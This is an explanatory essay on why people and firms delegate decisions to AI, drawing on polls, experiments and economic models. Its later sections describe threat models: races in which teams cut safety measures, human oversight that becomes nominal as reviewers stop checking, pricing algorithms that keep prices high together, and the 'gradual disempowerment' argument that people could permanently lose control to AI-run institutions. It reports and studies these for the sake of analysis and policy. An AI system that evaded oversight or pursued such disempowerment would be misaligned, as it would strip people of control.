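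An older poll found much more opposition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62 per cent of respondents in 28 countries opposed weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, while 21 per cent supported them. Ipsos conducted both surveys online, but a campaign for a ban commissioned the older one, in December 2020. The two surveys covered different countries, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between them. Wording probably mattered too. A "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" sounds less alarming than a weapon that picks its own targets, and Jungherr and colleagues expect principled objections to matter more if the question described an offensive weapon.

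The wording may also explain why people strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death, yet gave a middling rating to a machine that does. Many perhaps did not think of destroying an enemy unit as killing the people in it. Whatever the reason, people's agreement with a general statement about human control is a poor guide to what they will accept in a particular case.

Principled objections to lethal autonomy made little difference to a person's average rating of the six uses, though they lowered ratings of the autonomous defence system. Belief in AI's benefits mattered most. With other attitudes held equal, people who rated those benefits one point higher rated military AI 0.45 points higher, while people who scored one point higher on hawkishness, meaning willingness to use military force, rated it 0.17 points higher.

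People who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that this could reflect a security dilemma, in which a country arms itself because it fears others and so gives them reason to arm. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and expects other countries to use it may not want her own country to go without. They also suggest that some people may simply see AI as powerful, and so rate both its risks and its usefulness highly. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question.

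Other answers in the survey give the security dilemma only mixed support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more supported military AI slightly more, as one would expect if they feared a rival. But across the nine countries, people with more confidence in international rules also supported it more, though they presumably had less to fear. The American experiment is better evidence that people respond to rivals, because it changed what respondents knew and measured the effect.

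### Whether the enemy or the error rate matters more

Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target can also change support for autonomous weapons. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about that risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, the risk information had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

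The four-country experiment varied who the enemy was, not whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so its result is consistent with the finding that support rises when a rival builds them. It suggests that facing a hostile state is not enough to raise support. People may need to hear that their side would be at a disadvantage without the weapons.

In *Algorithmic Aversion*, an earlier American experiment from the same group, 999 participants read about a United Nations-mandated operation against insurgents and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Participants were generally averse to the autonomous drone, but opinion shifted quickly towards it when its risk of hitting the wrong target was even slightly lower. Stating that military commanders would be responsible for civilian deaths had no clear effect.

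The participants in the drone experiment, unlike the people Quinnipiac asked about medical scans, could not choose to have a human and a machine work together. They had to choose between human control and fewer mistakes, and many gave up human control. Armies may face the same choice when combat is too fast for a person to approve each shot.

Polls leave it unclear how many people would object to an accurate autonomous weapon. ITIF (2026) reports that 75 per cent of Americans say AI is not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The word "yet" leaves open whether they would accept such decisions from a more reliable AI. But Rocco's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* describes a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in which 75 per cent also agreed that decisions to use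 lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, with no mention of reliability. Some people may always object to machines that kill, while others would stop objecting if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

A treaty that rivals could verify might reassure people who want autonomous weapons only because other countries have them, but it would not satisfy those who want them because they expect fewer civilian deaths. *Algorithmic Aversion* warns that the public could increasingly demand the use of autonomous weapons if they become better than human-operated ones at telling targets apart.

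## What people do in experiments when they can delegate

In an experiment, unlike a survey, researchers can design games in which players' earnings depend on whether they hand a decision to software. They can then measure how much money people will give up to keep control, and whether that choice costs anyone else money.

### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 243 people online and put them in groups of three to trade coloured chips. Players valued the chips differently and knew only their own values, so a well-chosen swap could benefit both sides. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer randomly picked one of them to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns. Players earned $10 for taking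 part, plus a bonus that averaged $4.50 and depended on how much value they had gained.

Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. As an adviser, the model recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not alter or veto it. Players decided each turn whether to use the AI, and their partners could not see whether they had.

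When Zhu and colleagues asked players which kind of help they would want in another game, 44 per cent chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent no help. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control". Yet groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI had captured about 54 per cent of the largest total gain possible. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, the coach by less than 3 and the adviser by less than 1.

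Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect, and the evidence for it is not strong. Luck alone would produce a difference that large about 3 times in 100, or 10 times in 100 after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The comparison groups also played at a different time, so they may have differed in other ways.

Players' behavior was much less lopsided than their stated preferences. They used the adviser for 55 per cent of their proposals and the delegate for 49 per cent, and 65 per cent of players let the delegate make at least one proposal. Only 19 per cent preferred the delegate, so at least 45 per cent of players let it act for them but preferred something else. A strong preference for making the final decision may therefore be a poor predictor of how often people will delegate when the only alternative is to do the work alone. Some of the preference may also have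 been caution about an unfamiliar tool, because the instructions did not mention that the AI bargained better than people.

### What control cost the group

People in this game tend to propose small, even swaps, often one chip for one, which look fair but leave much of the possible gain unclaimed. The AI proposed larger trades, of 12 or 13 chips compared with about 10. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, and they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it. The coach had less influence. Only 31 per cent of its users changed their offer after reading its comments, and they kept their first answer 96 per cent of the time when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer. Players had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took about 11 of those to respond.

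Trades that players proposed with the adviser's help created 3.2 units of value for the two sides together, compared with 2.7 for trades they proposed alone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people lose some of the benefit of the AI's skill when they edit or ignore its suggestions, and that the delegate does better because nobody can change its decisions.

Their own trading records support this only in part. Players completed 158 trades with AI help in adviser games, worth 3.2 units each, and 160 in delegate games, worth 3.3 each. The difference was larger for trades that people proposed without help. They completed 157 of these in adviser games, worth 2.7 each, and 186 in delegate games, worth 3.1 each. Unassisted trades thus account for almost nine-tenths of the delegate's lead over the adviser, and edits to AI proposals cannot directly explain that part of the lead.

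Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved the whole market. Players who had access to the delegate in a game but never used it gained 21.6 per cent more than players in groups without AI. Those who did use it gained about 12 per cent more. If these figures are right, delegation also benefited other players, and people who insisted on making their own proposals cost their partners money as well as themselves. Players in the chip game delegated too little, and their wish for control held the group back, whereas each firm in the first hiring game has too much reason to delegate.

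The 21.6 per cent figure is uncertain, however, and narrowly missed statistical significance even before correction. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that, because players chose whether to use the delegate, the best bargainers may have been the ones who kept their turns. They also point out that adviser games had just as many good AI trades, but players in those games who went without help gained nothing extra.

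Even a firm result would not show what happens in other settings. A chip trader can gain only from a deal that a partner accepts, so a better proposer will usually help the partner too, whereas an employer can hire a candidate first without its rival's consent. The players also met for a single session, and nobody held them responsible for a bad trade. People who must trade with each other again may find small, even swaps worthwhile despite the smaller gains, because they build trust. Partners who knew that they were dealing with an AI might also have been more suspicious of its offers.

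### Delegating when everyone could lose

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had people play a collective-risk game in groups of six. Each member started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90 per cent chance that they all lost everything. A group reaches 120 if every member pays 2 each round, which leaves each with 20. But a member who pays nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference.

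Eight of 12 groups whose members made their own decisions in each round reached the target. In another 15 groups, each member chose one of five simple programs to play for them before the first round and then could only watch. For example, one program always paid 2, and another paid only when the others had paid little. Thirteen of these groups reached the target, as did seven of eight groups whose members set up their own programs.

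These samples are small. If delegation made no difference, the groups playing by hand would still do at least this much worse by chance about one time in six. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that COVID-19 prevented further sessions and that most participants were university students.

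The programs followed fixed rules and were far simpler than modern AI. If they helped, they probably did so by binding people to a plan. Someone who has chosen a program in advance cannot angrily stop paying when another member pays nothing.

Most participants who had delegated nevertheless said they would rather play for themselves next time. Those who had set up their own programs were more willing to delegate again, so some of the reluctance may have come from having to accept somebody else's rules. Delegation also made payoffs less equal, which may have put people off. Distrust was another reason. In further groups of three people and three programs, 80 per cent of the people whose group failed thought the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed slightly more.

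A larger follow-up gives people better reason to want control. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played in groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 and faced a 50 per cent chance of loss if it fell short. When members could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91 per cent of the groups playing by hand reached the target, compared with about half of those that had to program an agent. When members could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates did not differ significantly.

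People who delegated were no more selfish than people who played by hand, and they contributed something in more of the rounds. But they couldn't watch the fund and adjust, so some groups contributed far too much while others fell just short. Delegation did seem to help people recover from failure. When Terrucha and colleagues ran an unannounced second game, delegators whose group had failed raised their contributions. Among groups that played by hand, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, though only seven had failed. Committing to a plan helps when people might otherwise give up on each other, but it hurts when they need to make small corrections to succeed.

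### Trained people and bad advice

The bargaining AI usually gave good advice, so overruling it was usually a mistake. Keeping the final decision is more valuable when the AI is wrong, if the person notices. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested whether future army officers notice an AI's mistakes more often than other people do. In 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

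Participants saw an aircraft and had seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

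The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, which gave the public more reason to take advice. But the gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and experience with it. They estimate that cadets followed the AI about 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and the public about 18 per cent.

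Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Cadets did this in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They infer that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

These rates probably exaggerate people's distrust. According to the paper, they cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which left 516 trials for the cadets. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, which makes only about 524 trials with any AI advice. The 516 trials therefore seem to include some in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

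The experiment suggests that trained members of an institution can make human control more than nominal, because they catch more of a machine's errors. Their trust also depends on what the institution tells them. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The description of the testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an army that wrongly described a system as well tested could lead even careful officers to trust it too much.

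It is unclear whether training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students and many people became more familiar with AI between the two surveys. Ten decisions are also too few to show how an officer's attention changes over hundreds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate AI may therefore make the remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

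### When the other player is a rival

Competition can give people a reason to delegate that is missing from the bargaining and collective-risk games. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants played in pairs as rival firms selling the same product. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less, and split evenly between the firms if the prices were equal. A third of participants set their own prices. Another third could delegate all their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each of five games. The rest could ask for the algorithm's recommendations and override them.

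The algorithm started at a price of 4 and stayed there as long as the rival did. If the rival undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had done so, then returned to 4. The table shows the average profit per round among participants who could hand over their pricing completely, with Firm A's profit first.

| | Firm B delegates | Firm B sets its own prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A delegates** | 120, 120 | 57, 95 |
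| **Firm A sets its own prices** | 95, 57 | 50, 50 |

A firm earned more on average if it delegated, regardless of what its rival did, and both firms earned the most when both delegated. Participants still delegated only about 53 per cent of the time, and did so less as they gained experience. Adoption was 29 percentage points higher among those who could override the algorithm, which fits the preference for an adviser in the chip game.

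Some participants refused to delegate because they had found a way to beat a rival who did. In one round they undercut the rival's algorithm by charging 3 and took all 60 customers, for a profit of 180. In the next round they and the algorithm both charged 1, which earned them 30, and then they undercut it again. They averaged 105 per round, less than the 120 they would have earned by always matching the algorithm's price, but the rival averaged only 15. Participants did this in 44 of the 127 pairs in which only one player had delegated. Normann and colleagues conclude that these people cared more about outperforming their opponent than about profit. Their rivals had reason to stop delegating, so competition discouraged delegation in this case.

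Customers in the pricing game benefited when participants kept control, because two algorithms would have held the price at 4 indefinitely. By the last game, the average price was about 2.7 among participants who could delegate fully and 2.2 among those who could override, compared with 3.1 where no algorithm was available. Keeping control lowered the firms' profits to the customers' benefit, whereas in the chip game it left less for everyone in the group.

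Participants in the pricing game decided whether to delegate before they knew what their rival had decided, and Normann and colleagues did not assign rivals' decisions at random. The experiment therefore can't show whether people become more willing to delegate when a rival does.

The AI race game comes closer to testing how people respond to a rival, although its players choose whether to cut safety, not whether to delegate. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, says a prize goes to whoever is ahead at the end, so pay depends partly on rank. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played in pairs. Their odds of cutting safety were about 1.8 times as high in the round after their opponent had done so. Participants who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

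This is how people would behave under competitive pressure, but the researchers found the pattern only after their original predictions had failed. They had expected people to take more care when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, and expected attitudes to risk to predict who cut safety.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether competition makes people delegate to AI against their wishes. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) say that more research is needed on how incentives affect cooperation and inequality in the long term when people delegate to AI. A direct test would first ask participants whether they wanted to decide for themselves, then randomly assign them a rival who delegates or one who does not. It would pay some participants for their own score and others only for beating their rival.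 If competition makes people delegate, those who face a delegating rival should do so more often, especially when only the winner earns money. A final vote on a binding rule against delegation would identify the people who had delegated only to keep up.

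## Mathematical models of competition and delegation

Economists can't recreate years of competition among thousands of firms in a laboratory, so they study it with mathematical models. They make assumptions about costs and payoffs, then work out what each firm would do. A model can show that a trap is possible and what would create it, but establishing that real firms are in one takes evidence about how they behave.

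### Firms that lay off each other's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. A worker who loses her job spends less, and most of the spending she cuts would have gone to other firms. Her employer therefore keeps all the savings from replacing her but bears only part of the lost sales.

The model has *N* identical firms, each with the same number of tasks and one worker per task. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Suppose the wage is 1 and AI does a task for 0.30, so the cost saving per task, *s*, is 0.70. A worker who loses her job recovers 30 per cent of her income from new work or benefits, which leaves her 0.70 poorer. If workers spend half their income on this industry's products, each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 0.35, which is the demand loss, *ℓ*. Some tasks are harder to automate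 than others, so a firm that has automated a share *a* of its tasks pays a friction cost of *ka* to automate the next one. Here *k* is 1. These values are illustrative.

Compared with a world without automation, a firm's profit per task changes by

*sa* − *ℓA* − ½*ka*²

where *A* is the average share automated across all the firms. The firms sell identical products at one price, so a fall in spending reduces everyone's revenue equally.

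A firm that automates a little more saves *s* and pays *ka* in friction on each extra task. Because it is only one of *N* firms, the average rises by only 1/*N* as much, and the firm's own lost sales come to *ℓ*/*N*. It stops when the saving no longer exceeds the two costs, at

*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If all the firms decided together, the average would rise as fast as each firm's own share, so each firm would count the full loss *ℓ* and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The table gives the results for the values above. Workers' income is measured per task and includes what they recover after a layoff.

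| | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All firms decide together** | 0.35 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| **2 firms compete** | 0.525 | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| **10 firms compete** | 0.665 | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| **Very many firms compete** | 0.70 | 0 | 0.51 |

With very many competitors, each firm automates twice as much as would be best for all of them, and the gain in profit disappears. A monopolist would choose an automation level of 0.35, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. In this model, competition makes both firms and workers poorer, although it usually protects people from firms.

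The joint optimum counts only profits. With these numbers, a government that valued a dollar of workers' income at even half a dollar of profit, and ignored the effect on consumers, would allow no automation at all. But automation in the basic model doesn't change how much the firms produce, so lower spending means lower prices, and anyone who still has an income can buy more with it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure omits this benefit when AI raises output. It also omits the benefit in the basic model, so their claim that the excess automation is pure waste is more convincing for profits than for society as a whole.

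### Why foresight does not help

Suppose the managers of ten firms all understand this model perfectly. If the other nine firms automate 0.35 of their tasks, the tenth gains 0.061 by doing the same and 0.111 by automating 0.665. If the other nine automate 0.665, the tenth loses 0.038 by choosing 0.35 and gains 0.012 by choosing 0.665. Automating more leaves it about 0.05 better off in both cases, because its choice cannot restore the sales that its rivals' automation has eliminated. A promise of restraint from the others would therefore not change its choice, whereas in an assurance problem it would.

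Without friction, each firm chooses between automating everything and automating nothing. This choice is a prisoner's dilemma if the saving per task is smaller than the total demand loss but larger than the firm's own share of that loss. For example, if AI did a task for 0.80, the saving would be 0.20. If ten firms all automated everything, each would lose 0.15 per task. But each would still gain 0.165 per task by automating, whatever the others did, because it would bear only 0.035 of the sales lost through its own automation.

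Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the demand loss that falls on rivals. With ten firms, the tax is nine-tenths of 0.35, or 0.315, which reduces a firm's saving to 0.385. Subtracting the firm's own lost sales of 0.035 leaves 0.35, so it stops automating at 0.35, the joint optimum. If the government returned the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, each would earn the full 0.061.

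They compare the tax with five other policies. A basic income for everyone would support spending, but firms would automate just as much, because it would add the same amount whether or not a firm automated. A tax on profits would not help, since whichever choice earns more before the tax also earns more after it. Giving workers a share of profits would narrow the gap without closing it, as would bargaining between firms and workers or among some of the firms. Retraining would also narrow it, by helping workers recover more of their income.

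Under the paper's formula, retraining could close the gap completely if workers recovered all their lost income, and firms would automate too little if workers moved into better-paid jobs. The conclusion that only a tax can work therefore depends on a judgment that full recovery is unlikely. Past waves of layoffs provide some support for that judgment, since workers who lost their jobs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. A law that capped automation at 35 per cent would also produce the joint optimum in this model, but it is not among the six policies. With either a cap or a tax, a government would have to know how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

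Fear of falling behind competitors plays no part in the basic model, because a firm gains just as much from automating whether or not its rivals do. It matters in an extension where AI also produces more per task than a person. Each firm then hopes to take customers from the others, but they all expand together and none gains customers. Better AI therefore widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them as a group, so the tax has to be higher.

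The paper does not claim that this is already happening. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the telltale sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and that this would require faster and larger job losses than have occurred so far.

### From lost customers to lost control

Layoffs and delegation can happen separately. A bank could let AI decide on loans and keep every loan officer as a salesperson, which would take no wages out of the economy. It could also lay off half its clerks and still have people make every decision.

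The reasoning about shares applies to any loss that one firm causes and others mostly bear. Suppose junior staff learn to judge loan applications by deciding easy ones. A bank that gives the easy ones to AI saves money now, but in ten years all the banks have fewer experienced people to hire. If there are ten banks, each might count only a tenth of that loss. However, nobody has measured such a loss, and it could be much smaller than the saving.

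Nobody in the layoff model values human judgment for its own sake, but such a preference is easy to add. If a firm's leaders valued each human decision at 0.20, they would treat the saving from automation as 0.50 instead of 0.70. Ten such firms would each automate 0.465 of their tasks instead of 0.665. The leaders' preference has its full effect because they decide what to automate. The same preference among applicants or the public would have no effect unless they took their money elsewhere or changed the law.

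Principled leaders also survive easily in this model because firms never go bankrupt and investors never replace managers. In reality, owners can choose who runs their firms and may prefer someone with fewer scruples.

### Choosing an agent with different aims

An owner can sometimes gain by appointing someone who doesn't share the owner's aims. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers described it in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed how competing owners would design their managers' pay.

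Suppose that two firms make the same product at no cost, and that it sells for 60 minus the total number of units they produce. If both managers maximise profit, each makes 20 units, the price is 20 and each firm earns 400. Now Firm A's owner offers the manager a bonus of 12 for every unit sold, and cuts the manager's fixed salary to pay for it. The manager will want to make more units than would maximise profit. Firm B's manager knows this and cuts production to keep the price from falling too far. A makes 28 units, B makes 16, and the price falls to 16. Firm A now earns 448, although its manager is no longer trying to maximise profit.

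| | Firm B pays no bonus | Firm B pays a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pays no bonus** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Firm A pays a bonus** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

Each owner earns more by paying the bonus, whatever the other does, so both pay it and each earns 288. Customers benefit because the price falls to 12.

The result reverses when firms compete by setting prices for products that differ somewhat. Owners then reward managers less for extra profit than it is worth, so the managers are less eager to undercut rivals. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) found that such firms behave more like a cartel. Similarly, in the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, two firms earned the highest profits when both used algorithms that would not undercut first.

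An AI system could take the manager's place. The advantage comes from binding the firm to a course of action that its rival must adapt to, so an owner might delegate to software that decides no better than a person, or even somewhat worse. But the rival has to know about the commitment and believe it, and it may not believe it if the owner can quickly reset the software.

Commitment can also help people cooperate, as it may have done in the collective-risk games. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which people behaved more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through an agent they had programmed.

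### Races for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It shows that competitors for one very large prize might risk their own destruction, which a firm in the layoff model never does.

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *m*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

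Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With *n* teams, these effects balance when each team's safety is

*m*/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. If *m* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely for two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent for five. So rivalry alone does not cause disaster here. It takes teams that mind a great deal who wins and can get ahead by taking risks. When skill matters more (a higher *m*), there is less to gain from cutting corners.

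The race is more dangerous when teams know more about skill levels. With two teams and the same starting values, the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds if each team learns its own skill level or both teams' levels. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader takes risks when it knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but not when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, because the weak teams that cut corners are then less likely to win.

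Human review could be one of the precautions that a team skips to save time. The model fits a race between states or AI companies better than ordinary business, where several firms can succeed at once and a mistake rarely ruins them all. Its result about information does not count against inspections, because the teams in the model learn about each other's skill and not their precautions. An agreement would need inspectors who could confirm, without revealing how advanced the system is, that people still review important decisions.

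### When people stop checking

Organisations can also lose control through many small choices by their own staff. In Hila's model, people either check AI output when it matters or accept it by default, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

Hila uses an equation to explain how the habit of accepting AI output could persist. In it, the benefit of relying on AI has two parts. The first is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes. The second grows with the number of people who work the same way, since shared tools and habits make collaboration easier. Quality eventually falls as more people rely on AI, because errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them.

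Suppose careful work takes two hours and has a quality of 1, or 0.5 per hour. Unchecked AI work takes one hour and has a quality of 0.9 while few people rely on it. Even if widespread use lowers that quality to 0.6, unchecked work still yields more quality per hour than careful work, so people keep choosing it while everyone's results get worse.

The second part of the equation complicates the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. If accepting AI's output is attractive mainly because others do it, each person would rather check it as long as most others did. A team might solve this assurance problem just by agreeing on a rule. Hila does not measure either part of the equation, so a manager can't use the model to determine which problem the staff have.

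It does not predict that everyone will stop checking. A minority who care about accuracy or want to understand their work could continue, and conversations among colleagues could make careless use embarrassing. Institutions could also require records of where each claim came from and punish people who don't keep them. Hila expects such rules to reduce careless use without ending it.

### The rising price of human oversight

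Even a firm that wants its staff to check AI's work may find it too expensive to motivate them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that reviewers of a reliable system spend nearly all their effort on work that was already correct, so they need more pay to stay alert.

Suppose that checking one AI decision takes a reviewer effort that she values at $1, and that checking always catches a mistake. The firm can't see whether she checks, so it pays a bonus for every decision that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she earns the bonus 90 per cent of the time without checking and every time if she checks. Checking is worth the effort to her only if the bonus is at least $10. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the bonus has to be at least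 $100.

Now suppose that each mistake costs the firm $1,000. With an error rate of 1 per cent, checking saves an average of $10 per decision for $1 of effort, but the firm would have to pay the reviewer $100 to get her to check. It might instead keep her at her ordinary wage, which gives her no financial reason to check. Her control would then be nominal, even though she would still make the final decision.

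*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to every payment scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work. More elaborate schemes of this kind may slow the rise in cost, but none can stop it as errors approach zero. The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. In the example, a $100 fine for each missed mistake would motivate the reviewer just as well as the bonus, and she would never have to pay it if she checked everything. The threat of losing a job or a professional licence may work the same way.

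As a solution, Yin and colleagues propose that the firm secretly insert mistakes into some of the AI's output and pay reviewers for catching them. If one decision in 20 contains a planted mistake and the reward is $20, checking earns the reviewer an average of $1 per decision however reliable the AI is. The firm pays about $1 instead of $100. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted mistakes from real ones, and the firm must know the right answers. The scheme is practical for labelling images but harder to use for hiring, where employers may never learn whether an applicant they rejected would have done better.

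Effort may also drop suddenly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) analyses a case in which a worker makes a full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then cuts back. If effort costs a fifth of what it can produce, that threshold is 80 per cent. A manager who saw diligent reviewers during a trial might therefore be wrong to expect the same after the AI is upgraded.

Skill can decline along with effort. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people keep their skills by handling the AI's failures. If they learn from failures as fast as they forget without practice, they must handle 91 per cent of cases themselves when the AI fails 10 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. If they learned as much from checking correct output, handling half the cases would be enough, however reliable the AI was.

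Firms don't always respond to these costs by removing people. According to Wharton, some may limit or delay their use of AI, or choose a less reliable system that keeps staff engaged, while others rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) finds that an employer who needs staff to study a decision carefully is more likely to let them make it. People have little reason to study a choice that software will make. An employer might therefore let people decide even if it doesn't value human control.

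In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that knowing when to let AI take a task and when to step in is a valuable skill. Reviewers who can predict where the AI will fail can check only those cases, which makes each check more likely to find an error. This would reduce the work of oversight, but it would also make the AI's decision final in every case they skip.

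### How the results change

These models are pessimistic partly because their players have so few options. Firms in the layoff model choose once, at the same time, and cannot punish each other. Suppose instead that the ten firms choose every year, and that they agree to automate only 0.35 of their tasks and to switch permanently to 0.665 if any firm cheats. Compared with keeping the agreement, cheating raises a firm's profit by 0.05 in the first year and lowers it by 0.05 in every later year. A firm therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it values profit next year more than half as much as the same profit this year, as most firms presumably do.

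Secrecy weakens this restraint. If cheating took five years to discover, restraint would hold only if firms valued each year's profit at 87 per cent or more of the previous year's. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that repeated dealings would help, because firms can't see how much their rivals automate and can't easily reverse their own automation. The second objection is weaker, because a punishment only has to deter cheating, and firms can punish a cheat by automating more even if nobody can go back.

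An agreement that binds only some firms helps less. If five of the ten firms chose their level of automation jointly, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks while the others stayed at 66.5%. The members' gain in profit would rise from 0.012 to 0.021 per task, but the outsiders' would rise to 0.036. Each member would do better by leaving, so the agreement needs penalties or a law that covers every firm. Competition law might also forbid the agreement, since firms that agree to limit automation are agreeing to keep their costs up.

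Liability works like a tax if it makes a firm pay for harm to others. A bank that had to compensate every applicant whom its software wrongly rejected would delegate less, or check more. But because liability depends on mistakes rather than on delegation, it would give the bank a reason to replace its loan officers if AI made fewer mistakes than they did. A tax on each delegated decision would discourage delegation however accurate the AI was, so it would sometimes lead to worse decisions. Voters who want people to decide because they expect people to make fewer mistakes should prefer liability, while those who want a person to decide even if that person is somewhat less accurate would need a tax or a legal requirement.

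## The argument that institutions will drift from human wishes, and its critics

A tax on delegated decisions can restrain firms only if a government is willing to impose it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think governments will become less willing. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people to function, and that AI could end this dependence. People could lose their influence through a long series of decisions, each of which made sense to whoever made it, without any AI having to rebel or seize power.

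The argument has five premises, which the paper arranges slightly differently:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes, military service and consent.
2. AI can do much of what people now do for institutions, so institutions will need people less.
3. Competition rewards institutions that replace people with AI.
4. As institutions come to need people less, votes, strikes and consumer choices lose much of their force.
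5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to influence what happens to them or to command resources. They expect that such a loss would be permanent and think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

### Power more than wishes

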